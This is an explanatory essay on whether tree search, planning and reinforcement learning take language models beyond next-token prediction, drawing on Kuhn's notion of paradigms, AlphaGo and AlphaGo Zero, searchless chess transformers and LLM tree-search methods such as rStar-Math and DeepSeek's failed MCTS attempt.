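# Do search and planning take language models beyond the next-token paradigm?

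## What is the next-token paradigm, and what would count as leaving it?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are the units the program divides text into, such as common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks and digits. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such models. Since 2023, developers have added search procedures that generate and compare several continuations, reinforcement learning (training by reward) on tasks whose answers a program can check, and long written reasoning before the answer. Researchers disagree over whether the result is a new kind of system or a stronger version of the old kind. They disagree partly about facts, but also to a large extent about what counts as the old kind.

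### How a language model works

Nearly all of these models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates the vector at each position with information from the vectors at earlier positions. The weight given to each earlier position depends on the vectors' content, so the vector for "it" can draw mostly on the noun that "it" refers to. A small neural network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine these computations.

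From single-token probabilities one gets the probability of a whole text by multiplying:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The probability of "the cat sat" is the probability of "the", times that of "cat" after "the", times that of "sat" after "the cat". This is the chain rule of probability, and it involves no approximation. It follows that for any distribution over sequences, some next-token predictor reproduces it exactly, a point that *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) makes and that both sides of the debate sometimes forget. This holds even for the distribution of correct proofs. Emitting one token after another therefore does not limit what a system can write, although training may not find the right predictor.

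Training consists of showing the model existing text and penalising it for each token to which it gave a low probability. The penalty is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. If the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds about 0.69 to the loss; at 0.01 it adds about 4.6, and at 1 it adds nothing. An optimisation procedure nudges the parameters, over and over, in the direction that lowers the loss. Throughout, the model receives the true preceding text as input and never its own guesses, an arrangement that researchers call teacher-forcing. What comes out is a base model.

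To write with a next-token predictor, a program samples one token from the predicted probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. This loop never deletes a token, so a popular objection is that errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has an over 86% chance of containing at least one error. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that only one exact answer is acceptable, which is more often true of a sum than of an essay. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the objection little weight for another reason. A model whose next-token predictions are 99% accurate has learned nearly everything it needed to, and a wrapper that catches errors and backtracks might recover the right answer. They worry more about cases where teacher-forcing never produces an accurate predictor, one of which comes up again below.

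### What people mean by the paradigm

When people talk about the "current paradigm" in AI, they usually mean the objective just described, the transformer, and the expectation that more parameters, data and computing power will keep making models more capable. Dario Amodei, who heads the developer Anthropic, illustrates this expectation with invented numbers in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, one that costs $10 million might solve 40%, and one that costs $100 million might solve 60%. The OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever was referring to the bet on this trend when he called 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling", a remark that the news site Transformer reports in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

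It is easy to drop one part of this bundle and keep the others. Mamba, for instance, is a network design without the transformer's attention, but researchers train it on the same next-token objective. A company could also keep the transformer and the objective but stop believing in the curve. Someone who announces the end of the paradigm may therefore mean the end of the transformer, the objective or belief in the curve, and the phrase "just predicting the next token" does not make clear which. The same article calls that phrase a sceptics' trope, but also a mechanically correct description of what the models do.

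### Finding a route

Search and planning come from a neighbouring field with its own vocabulary, which a small map can explain. Five roads leave a town square. Each runs through a few villages and then ends, without branching, and a driver cannot turn round. One road ends at the village the driver wants to reach.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For example, "At the square, take any of the five roads with equal probability" is a policy. A value function estimates how good the outcome will be from a given situation. The value is 1 on the right road and 0 on the other four. At the square, the value depends on the policy. It is one fifth under the random policy and 1 under a policy that always picks the right road. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) defines value this way, as the expected return from a state under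 a particular policy.

A world model predicts what follows from an action. The driver's map is a world model in this sense, since it shows which village the north road out of the square leads to. Search means generating several possible continuations, evaluating them and using the evaluations to decide which to pursue. The driver searches by tracing each of the five roads with a finger to see where it ends. Planning is broader and means choosing actions by working out their consequences before acting. The driver can plan on this map without searching by tracing the route back from the destination, because each village has only one neighbour on the side of the square and there is never a choice of road. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combined a policy, a value function and a search, which is why developers' current work on language models is so often compared to it.

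A language model fits this scheme almost directly. The situation is the text so far, the possible actions are the tokens in the vocabulary, and each action adds one token to the text, so $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is a policy. Li's survey treats writing code this way, with the share of tests that the finished program passes as the reward. For mathematical word problems, researchers more often count a whole reasoning step as one action. A base model is therefore already a policy, learned by imitation, before any reinforcement learning.

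A base model has no separate value estimate and no procedure for comparing continuations. Developers can prompt the same network to provide substitutes. Some of the systems that Li collects prompt a language model to grade a half-finished solution, so that it serves as the value function. Others prompt it to describe how a table of coloured blocks will look after someone has picked up the brown one, so that it serves as the world model. When somebody claims that a system "adds" a value function, they may therefore mean a newly trained network or a second prompt to the old one.

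People use "planning" in two senses that differ in what counts as an action. Suppose a model writes out five candidate routes and then recommends one. If the actions are the driver's turns, the model has planned, because nobody has driven yet. If the actions are tokens, it was already acting when it wrote out the routes.

### Kuhn's paradigms and the looser kind

The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn gave the word "paradigm" its prestige. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) used it for achievements that "for a time provide model problems and solutions" to a community of researchers, such as Newton's *Principia* and Franklin's account of electricity. Such an achievement must be striking enough to draw people away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. They then do normal science, which means solving puzzles on the pattern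 of the model solution, or exemplar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, researchers use the exemplar to find new puzzles, to find ways to attack them and to judge the answers.

Kuhn argues that an anomaly, a result that violates expectation, does not by itself discredit a paradigm. For sixty years after Newton's first computation, the predicted motion of the moon's perigee, the point where the moon comes closest to the earth, was only half of what astronomers observed. A few people proposed changing the law of gravitation, but most waited, and in 1750 Clairaut showed that the law could stand because the error was in the mathematics used to apply it. When the best people in a field repeatedly fail to resolve important anomalies, researchers may lose confidence in the paradigm and the field may enter a crisis. Even then, the old methods can turn out to be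 enough, or researchers can shelve the problem. Kuhn uses the word "revolution" only when a new paradigm replaces the old one, and he describes it as a "reconstruction of the field from new fundamentals" rather than an extension of the old paradigm.

A revolution in Kuhn's sense also changes what counts as a good answer. Many of Newton's successors thought a theory of gravity had to explain the pull mechanically. By the middle of the eighteenth century, physicists had mostly stopped looking for such an explanation and accepted attraction as a basic property of matter. Chemists before Lavoisier thought they had to explain why metals resemble one another. For much of the nineteenth century, chemists didn't fault a theory for leaving such qualities unexplained. Kuhn argued that two camps with different standards will "talk through each other", since each paradigm does well by its own criteria.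 In language modelling, a change of this sort might be researchers judging a model by the share of checkable problems it solves instead of its loss on unseen text.

Yet Kuhn gives no clear yes-or-no test. In the postscript to his second edition, he reported that a sympathetic reader had found at least twenty-two uses of "paradigm" in the book. He then separated two senses of the word, using "disciplinary matrix" for all the commitments a community shares and "exemplars" for one part of them, the solved problems that the community uses as examples. He also allowed that a revolution need not follow a crisis, and may happen in a community of fewer than twenty-five people without anyone outside noticing. By that standard, a field as busy as AI could have several revolutions a year. Kuhn was also writing about the sciences, whereas language modelling is in large part engineering.

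AI writers use "paradigm" even more freely. Under the heading "Shifting the paradigm", Amodei explains that the thing being scaled sometimes "changes a bit". His example is the move in 2024 to reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) calls the same move "an additional paradigm", which companies may keep scaling alongside the old one, whereas Kuhn thought two paradigms could rarely coexist peacefully in a mature science. In a review of the year that Willison (2025) quotes, the researcher Andrej Karpathy called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers, a "new major stage to add to this mix". The three sources describe the same development differently, but none misreports it.

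### Four tests

It is more useful to ask what exactly an addition changes. Four questions cover the ground.

1. Does it change the architecture? Replacing the transformer with Mamba does. Giving the same network different parameter values does not.
2. Does it change the training signal? It does if something other than the match with the next token of an existing text drives the updates, such as a reward for a correct answer. More text, or better text, leaves the signal as it was.
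3. Does it change the computation at answer time? Generating ten answers and choosing among them does. A longer answer is a borderline case, because the amount of computation grows while the loop stays the same.
4. Does it change the range of problems that the system can solve? The answer depends on how many attempts the older system gets. Researchers write pass@k for the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, and an addition can raise pass@1 a great deal without touching pass@1000.

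The five roads show how these can differ. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on maps of this shape, with the list of road segments, the start and the destination as the prompt and the correct route as the text to predict. Under teacher-forcing, when the model has to predict the third village, the input already contains the second. Only one segment leads onward from there, so the model can look up the answer without using the destination. Only the choice at the square requires looking ahead, and the model has to learn this from that one token, because it can predict the rest of the route by lookup. Transformers and Mamba both failed on new maps of the kind they had trained on. Switching networks therefore passes the architecture test but did not extend the range. Training the model to predict several tokens of the route without seeing the earlier ones overcame the failure in some settings.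 This changed the training signal and, in those settings, also extended the range.

A model that has learned only the lookup picks one of the five roads at random, follows it without error and reaches the destination one time in five. With a wrapper, a few lines of code that sample ten routes and keep one that ends at the destination, the system succeeds about 89% of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan write that no wrapper can salvage a plan from a model that failed in training, but on a map this small, the model doesn't need a plan if the wrapper can check the endpoint. The wrapper changes the computation at answer time and leaves the network, its parameters and its training objective as they were, so whether the system has fundamentally changed depends on which of these is being judged.

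They could still disagree about range, because the model's pass@10 was already 89% before anyone wrote the wrapper. On a harder map with twenty such junctions in a row, five roads at each, and no sign of a mistake until the end, choosing at random gets the whole route right about once in 95 trillion attempts, too rarely for any practical number of samples to help. To extend the range, an addition has to judge a route before it is complete or improve the choice at each junction.

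## What did search contribute to AlphaGo and other game programs?

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, by four games to one. DeepMind also measured how well some of the program's parts play on their own, which makes it possible to quantify how much search contributed in board games.

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 80, so no computer can examine every sequence. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, reduced the search with a value function, which lets the program stop looking ahead before the game is over, and a policy, which lets it ignore most of the legal moves.

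### The policy and value networks

AlphaGo's policy network was initially very close to a base model. The team trained a 13-layer network on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on an internet server, so that it gave high probability to the move the human played next. The objective is the same as in language modelling, with moves in place of tokens. On positions it had not seen, the network's first choice matched the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group.

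The team then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself, raising the probability of the moves it made in games it won and lowering the probability of those it made in games it lost. This copy beat the original imitation-trained network in more than 80% of games. Without using search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which ran 100,000 simulations for every move. AlphaGo therefore had a good part of its strength before the team added tree search.

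The value network takes a position and returns one number, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The team first trained it on complete human games, but it memorised them because successive positions differ by a single stone and share the same result. The team solved this by having the stronger policy network play more than 30 million games against itself and taking one position from each. The human archive held only 160,000 games, so imitation data alone could not have supplied this training set.

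### One simulation, step by step

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows a tree of possible futures from the current position. For each move $a$ from a position $s$, the program stores the prior $P(s,a)$, which is the probability the policy network gave the move; $N(s,a)$, the number of times the search has tried it; and $Q(s,a)$, the average evaluation of the positions the search reached through it. AlphaGo builds this tree by repeating four steps thousands of times.

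1. *Selection.* Starting from the current position, the program goes down the tree, at each point taking the move with the highest score:

$$a = \arg\max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + c \cdot P(s,a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)} \right]$$

Here $N(s)$ is the total number of visits to all moves from $s$, and $c$ is a constant that sets how much the program explores.

2. *Expansion.* When simulations have reached a position at the edge of the tree often enough, the program adds it to the tree, and the policy network supplies priors for the moves from there.

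3. *Evaluation.* The value network estimates who will win from the position at the edge. AlphaGo also plays the game out to the end with a crude policy that needs two microseconds per move instead of three milliseconds, which researchers call a rollout. It averages the two results.

4. *Backup.* The program goes back up the path it took, adds one to the visit count of each move on it, and updates each $Q$ with the new evaluation.

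When search time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest $Q$, because a high average over a few visits may be a fluke.

The AlphaGo team found that the network trained to imitate human moves gave the search better priors than the stronger network trained by self-play. They suggest this is because humans choose from a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Search works better with several reasonable candidates than with only one.

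### How a search can prefer an unlikely move

The second term of the selection score is a bonus for moves with a high prior or few visits. Suppose $c = 1$ and the search has made 100 visits from a position, divided between two moves.

| | Prior $P$ | Visits $N(s,a)$ | Average value $Q$ | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.60 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.60 × 10 / 91 = 0.066 | 0.566 |
| Move B | 0.05 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.05 × 10 / 11 = 0.045 | 0.595 |

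The program tries B next, although the policy network rated it one-twelfth as likely as A, because A has lost most of its bonus and B's results so far have been slightly better. If they stay better, the program will keep visiting B, and AlphaGo may end up playing it. If further simulations find a refutation, B's $Q$ falls and the program goes back to A.

AlphaGo used a larger constant, $c = 5$, which gives the priors more weight and delays the switch to B without preventing it. With that setting, A would score 0.830 and B 0.777, and if the two averages did not change, the program would try A another 19 times before trying B.

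The best-known example of AlphaGo choosing an unlikely move is move 37 of the second game against Lee, a stone on the fifth line that commentators at first thought was a mistake. According to Envisioning's *Move 37*, a secondary account, the policy network estimated the chance of a human playing there at about 1 in 10,000. The search can still explore a move with a prior that low. If all moves looked equally good, the selection rule would distribute visits in proportion to the priors, and this move would get its first visit after about 10,000 simulations. That would not take long, since a single processor thread in the 2016 program could play about 1,000 rollouts per second from an empty board.

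The networks also contributed to the result. The policy network had learned from human games, so "unlikely" here means unlikely for a human. The value network had learned from games that the program played against itself, and it could give high values to positions that human players avoided. Without good evaluations, nothing would have led the search back to the move after the first visit.

### AlphaGo Zero and search as a teacher

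AlphaGo used search only to choose moves and, in the version that beat Lee, to generate games for the value network. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that also used search to train its policy. AlphaGo Zero started with random parameters and trained without human games. It used a single network to output both the move probabilities $p$ and the value $v$, and it did not use rollouts.

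The training loop works as follows. The program plays a game against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. It converts the visit counts into a probability distribution $\pi$ over moves and records it. At the end it also records the winner, $z$, as 1 or −1 from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

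$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a) \log p(a)$$

along with a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large. The first part trains the value output to predict the winner. The second part is the cross-entropy loss again, but with a distribution that a search has produced as the target.

Suppose that, in the example above, the search ends with half its visits on B and 40% on A. The network had given B a probability of 0.05, and training now pushes that towards 0.50. When a similar position comes up in a later game, the search starts with B as a leading candidate and can use its simulations to explore the moves that follow. It will usually improve on the network's probabilities again, and the network then learns from the result.

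The training loop has several safeguards against its own mistakes. At the root of each search, the program mixes random noise into the priors with a weight of 25%, so that it still tries moves to which the network has learned to give low probability. During the main runs, a new network replaced the old one as the source of games only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game match. The rules, not the network, determine the result of each game, so the value output cannot drift far from what actually wins.

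AlphaGo's earlier self-play training had a cruder signal, because a won game raised the probability of all the winner's moves, including the bad ones. In *Eric Jang*, an interview with a roboticist who rebuilt AlphaGo, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that tree search avoids this problem by suggesting a "strictly better action every single move". Silver and colleagues claim only that the search usually selects much stronger moves, so "strictly" is too strong. The comparison still explains why the loop learns so much from each game.

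After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that beat Lee. After 72 hours, it defeated that version by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's specialised chips while the older version used 48. The team also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted professional players' moves more accurately than the self-taught one (54.3% against 49.0%), but the self-taught player was beating it within a day of training.

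### Switching the search off

The team also tested the final network, after 40 days of training, without search. This player always took the move with the highest probability. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055, while the full program with five seconds per move reached 5,185. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games. By extrapolation, a gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000, though nobody could play enough games to check this.

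The 2016 program's results allow a rough estimate of how much search added. Without search, its policy network won 85% of games against Pachi, which corresponds to a lead of about 300 rating points. Pachi was rated 1,298 in the team's tournament, where it ran more simulations than in that test, so the policy network alone would be rated at most about 1,600. With search on a single machine, AlphaGo was rated 2,890. Increasing the hardware from 8 graphics chips and 48 processors to 176 and 1,202 raised the rating only to 3,140. The first few seconds of search thus raised the rating far more than the next twentyfold increase in hardware, a pattern that matters for the cost of computation at answer time.

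The distributed version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 needed 176 graphics chips to search, and is rated 3,144 in the same comparison. Two years later, a network playing its first choice without search was almost as strong, at 3,055. The network had learned from the results of millions of searches, and its parameters now held much of what those searches found. The 2,130 points therefore measure what search adds during play, but not what search had already added to the network during training.

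The gap is smaller in chess. DeepMind extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and the Japanese game shogi as AlphaZero, and volunteers built an open-source version, Leela Chess Zero. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament that included both, with and without search. The "value only" player tries each legal move and picks the one that leads to the position with the best value.

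| Program | Policy only | Value only | With tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go, 5 seconds per move) | 3,055 | – | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess, 400 simulations) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess, 400 simulations) | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Ratings for Go and chess are on separate scales, so only the gaps within a row are meaningful, and even these depend on how long the search runs. In chess, a search of 400 simulations added about 570 to 690 points to a policy network's rating and about 440 to 480 to a value network's. The gain also depends on the baseline, because a player that evaluates every possible next position is already searching one move deep by the definition used here. Leela's value network without tree search came within 52 points of AlphaZero with it. A better network can therefore make up for the lack of a tree search, at least one this short.

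### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues tested how far this substitution can go. They collected 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion labelled moves and would have taken one machine about 8,864 days. They then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict Stockfish's estimates. To play, the program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without looking at the opponent's replies.

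Against humans in fast games on Lichess, the model reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with search. Solving a puzzle meant finding the whole winning sequence. Memorisation cannot explain the model's score, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appear in its training data. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model from OpenAI that received the game as a list of moves, solved 66.5%.

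Against other programs, however, the transformer's rating was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues offer several explanations: humans tend to resign in lost positions while programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs may punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Stockfish scored 2,713 against programs when given the same thinking time it had used to produce the labels. The network therefore did not fully match Stockfish, and the researchers could not tell whether a larger one would.

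The program also used some search during play. In an overwhelmingly good position, many moves have an estimated chance of winning near 100%, and a network with no memory of its earlier moves may switch between winning plans without completing any. When its top five moves all scored above 99%, the program therefore checked those scores with Stockfish and, if they were confirmed, played the move Stockfish rated highest among the five. Ruoss and colleagues treat this as a minor technical fix, which is reasonable for a player that has already reached a winning position, but the network still lacked the ability to follow a plan through to the end in such positions.

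The more important qualification is that the labels came from Stockfish, which searches, so the transformer learned to predict in one step the results of a many-step search. Ruoss and colleagues write that a network trained this way is unlikely to do much better than its teacher. AlphaGo Zero is not limited by a fixed teacher, because each improvement in the network also improves the search that produces its training targets.

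Leela's newer networks followed that second route. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines one called BT4, which plays at grandmaster level with its policy network alone. It doesn't search when it picks a move, but it comes from a line of models trained on games of self-play that used tree search. These results are good evidence that a transformer can play strong chess without searching during a game, but much weaker evidence about whether it could have become so strong without search at any stage.

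The strongest chess engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives computer-chess ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela on 19 April 2026. These can't be compared directly with the Lichess rating of 2,895 because the scales differ. But in the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, the four players that searched took the first four places.

### Poker

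Poker is harder to search than Go because players cannot see each other's cards. The value of a move in Go depends only on the position, but in poker it also depends on what the opponent infers from the move. A player who bets only on strong hands therefore reveals when their hand is strong. A search for one best move, like AlphaGo's, would lead to this mistake. A poker program has to work out how often to bet, call or fold with each hand it might hold.

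As a doctoral student of Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, Noam Brown built the first program to beat top players at no-limit Texas hold'em. In Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR*, he says the aim was to find an equilibrium, a strategy that opponents could not beat even if they knew it. Brown credits computation during play with much of what programs achieved in both poker and Go, and he expected "huge, huge gains" if someone found a way to do the same for language models. But he added that the methods for the two games were always "relatively domain specific". The poker work shows that search can succeed when players have hidden information, but that one difference from Go required a different kind of search.

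### What Go supplies for free

Silver and colleagues stress that AlphaGo Zero used no human knowledge beyond the rules of Go, but those rules provide a great deal. They give the program an exact world model, because it can compute the position after any sequence of moves without error. Even when it looks 50 moves ahead and evaluates the position badly, the position is the one those moves would produce. The rules also stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected, so every position can stand for eight.

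A Go player never has more than 362 choices, counting the option to pass, and each is a complete action with a clear effect. The search's selection rule depends on this because it has to visit moves repeatedly before their average values are informative. The rule works poorly for text partly because a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, most of which have no clear effect on their own.

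Self-play gives the program an opponent exactly as strong as itself. At first both sides play randomly, but one of them still wins, so the program can learn from the start. As the program improves, so does its opponent, and the games remain difficult. Generating new games takes only computing time, and the 40-day run produced 29 million of them.

Finally, every game ends in an indisputable result, although even Go needed a small adjustment to ensure this. Human players usually stop when they agree on who owns which area, and play on if they disagree. A program in training cannot rely on such an agreement, so AlphaGo Zero trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which define a score for any final position, even one that looks unfinished to a human. The team also ended any game that reached 722 moves.

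## What happens when a tree search is built around a language model?

A tree search built around a language model needs substitutes for what the rules of Go supply. The world model is easy to supply, because a program can append new text to the text so far without error. It is much harder to tell which pieces of text are worth considering and whether a half-finished argument is likely to succeed.

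### What the tree is made of

Each node of the tree is usually a partial solution, and developers have to decide how much text counts as one move. The smallest possible move is one token, and *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes token-level searches guided by the model's next-token probabilities. But a 200-token answer then needs a tree 200 levels deep, with many thousands of possible branches at each node. Many systems therefore use a line, a sentence or a reasoning step as the move. The model samples a few possible next steps, and the search considers only those. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), also lists systems in which each node is a complete solution and each move rewrites it.

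The program then has to score the partial solutions. The simplest evaluator is the language model itself, given a second prompt. The program can also use the average log-probability of the tokens so far, which measures the model's confidence in them. Or it can use rollouts, as Go programs did, where the model finishes the solution several times from the current point and the program checks how often the answer is right. Rollouts use many tokens and require a way to check the answer. Developers can also train a separate model to do the scoring. An outcome reward model scores only finished answers, while a process reward model scores individual steps, so it can mark down the third line of a calculation before the language model writes the rest.

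Beam search is a simple way of using the scores. For example, a program might start with 16 partial solutions, keep the 4 with the highest scores, and sample 4 continuations of each, which gives it 16 again. It never returns to a partial solution it has dropped, whereas Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can, because it keeps the tree and uses visit counts and average values to choose which branch to explore next.

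Tree search doesn't change the language model's parameters or its token-by-token loop. It clearly passes one of the four tests, the one about computation at answer time, and a process reward model adds a second network with its own training signal. Whether the search also extends the range of solvable problems depends on how informative the scores are. On the map with twenty junctions, a tree search with uninformative scores would do no better than random sampling.

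### From Tree of Thoughts to rStar-Math

Yao and colleagues published Tree of Thoughts in 2023. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* describes it as a method in which the model assesses its own candidate "thoughts" and a standard procedure, such as breadth-first or depth-first search, selects which to develop.

Later researchers have reused one of its tasks, Game24, in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers, using each once. From 2, 5, 8 and 11, for example, one can compute 11 − 5 = 6, then 8 / 2 = 4, then 6 × 4 = 24. Starting with 11 + 8 = 19 looks promising because 19 + 5 = 24, but this leaves the 2 unused, and no other combination of 2, 5 and 19 works. A model that continues from 19 can't solve the puzzle unless it starts again. A tree search can give the remaining numbers a low score and go back to try another first step. The puzzle is unusually well suited to tree search,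 though, because there are at most 36 first steps, 18 second steps and 6 last ones. An ordinary program can try all 3,888 sequences without a language model.

*AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Wan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) took the analogy with Go further by using a trained value model to guide MCTS. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same set-up and explains how the value model is trained. Ugadiarov and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on worked solutions and had it write dozens of different solutions to each training problem. Each solution scored 1 if its final answer was right and 0 otherwise. They then trained a network with the same body as Llama 2 and one extra output to predict this score from each intermediate line. The output therefore estimates how often the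 fine-tuned Llama 2 reaches the right answer from that line. They report that the 2024 system, using only 5 to 15 simulations and about 500 tokens, substantially outperformed standard ways of generating text.

Guan and colleagues' rStar-Math (2025) used search to train the model as well as to answer, as AlphaGo Zero had done. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) summarises the method. A small language model writes each step both as an explanation and as Python code, and the system runs the code to check the step. MCTS produces solutions to problems from a set of 747,000, and these solutions are used to train the next version of the model and its process reward model. The cycle runs four times. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model solved 90.0% of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, beating OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview. It also solved 53.3% of the AIME, a qualifying exam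 for the US mathematical olympiad. Because the system combines retraining with search, these scores don't show how much the tree search alone contributed.

These results are also out of date. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports similar results for a 7-billion-parameter model without a tree search. DeepSeek trained the model to imitate text written by R1, its much larger reasoning model. With one chain of thought per problem, the small model solved 92.8% of MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, and 55.5% of the 2024 AIME problems. If a strong teacher already exists, then, a small model can reach this level by imitating it, which is simpler than using search to produce its own training data.

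### Board games in text

AlphaGo's method works well with a language model's architecture when the task is still a board game. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer with the architecture of Google's Gemini models only on games in text form. It plays chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled starting position), Connect Four and Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Given a position, the network lists legal moves, each followed by one of 64 tokens that stand for ranges of winning probability. It can also write out the position that a move leads to, so the same network serves as policy, value function and world model.

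Schultz and colleagues trained their network on winning probabilities from game engines, as Ruoss and colleagues did with Stockfish for their searchless chess player. Schultz and colleagues also trained the network to predict the engine's move, so that it could finish won games without Stockfish's help.

The external search is an MCTS program that gets all its information about the game from the network. In chess, it does not use a game engine even for the rules. This is risky because an error in tracking the board would corrupt every position below it in the tree. On randomly generated boards unlike those of normal games, the network updated the position correctly 99.6% of the time. If the network's output breaks the required format, the search gives that branch a value of minus infinity and avoids it. In Hex, an engine supplied the rules because the network had not learned to track the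 board well enough.

Playing strength rose with the number of simulations in all four games. The ratings below come from the team's own tournaments. Each game has a separate scale, on which a basic MCTS program with random rollouts scores 0.

| Search per move | Chess | Chess960 | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,367 | 1,278 | 98 | 713 |
| 100 simulations | 1,435 | 1,377 | 342 | 884 |
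| 250 simulations | 1,542 | 1,432 | 428 | 1,002 |
| 500 simulations | 1,592 | 1,506 | 445 | 1,048 |
| 1,000 simulations | 1,633 | 1,561 | 499 | – |
| 2,000 simulations | 1,707 | 1,602 | – | – |

In chess, 2,000 simulations added 340 points, and each doubling between 100 and 2,000 added about 60. The first jump in Connect Four and Hex somewhat overstates the effect of search, because the player without search used only the most likely of the 64 ranges for each move, while the searching players averaged over all of them. In chess, averaging alone added 50 points.

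The chess program's rating rose from 2,923 to 3,209 on a scale tied to computer-chess ratings. Schultz and colleagues call this grandmaster level with about as much search as a human does, since a player considers perhaps 100 to 1,000 moves per decision. But the reference ratings come from blitz games, and with search the program is too slow to play blitz. Memorisation is unlikely to explain its strength, because only 10% of the positions in the network's evaluation appear in its training data, and practically none of those between moves 20 and 50 do.

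In internal search, the network carries out the search itself, without an outer program. Schultz and colleagues wrote out search trees as text and fine-tuned the network on a mixture of 60% ordinary game data and 40% trees. The trees follow the minimax principle, which scores each move by assuming that the opponent makes the best reply. A prompt specifies how many moves to consider at each point and how many steps to look ahead. The network then writes the positions, the values and the final choice in one continuous output. In one example, it first rated a move to d6 highest, then explored three lines one step further and switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

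The network produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 test positions, and its rating rose as the trees grew longer. The team had to stop these games once one side had a decisive advantage, because the network hadn't learned to finish them quickly. Still, internal search blurs the boundary between searching and writing, because a next-token predictor that has learned to write in the format of a search replaces the program outside the model.

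These results are weaker evidence about language than the paper's title suggests. The model cannot hold a conversation, and its training depended on huge numbers of positions evaluated by reliable engines. Schultz and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to adding ordinary language to a larger model, but they leave open how to design a good value function for general conversation.

### DeepSeek's failed attempts

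DeepSeek tried to copy AlphaGo's training loop and found that nothing evaluates mathematical arguments as well as Stockfish evaluates chess positions. In an appendix on unsuccessful attempts, *DeepSeek-R1* describes prompting the model to mark the separate steps of its reasoning so that MCTS, guided by a value model, could search through them. The team then trained both the language model and the value model on the answers the search found, and repeated the process. This procedure is close to AlphaGo Zero's, and each round was supposed to improve the next in the same way.

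DeepSeek gives two reasons why its tree search fell short. First, the space of possible texts is exponentially larger than that of chess positions, so the team limited how far each node could be extended, and the search could then get stuck on a solution that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. Second, the value model guides every step of the search, so its errors affect everything the search produces, and DeepSeek found a sufficiently fine-grained one inherently hard to train. Without a value model that kept improving, repeated rounds of search and training could do little to improve the results.

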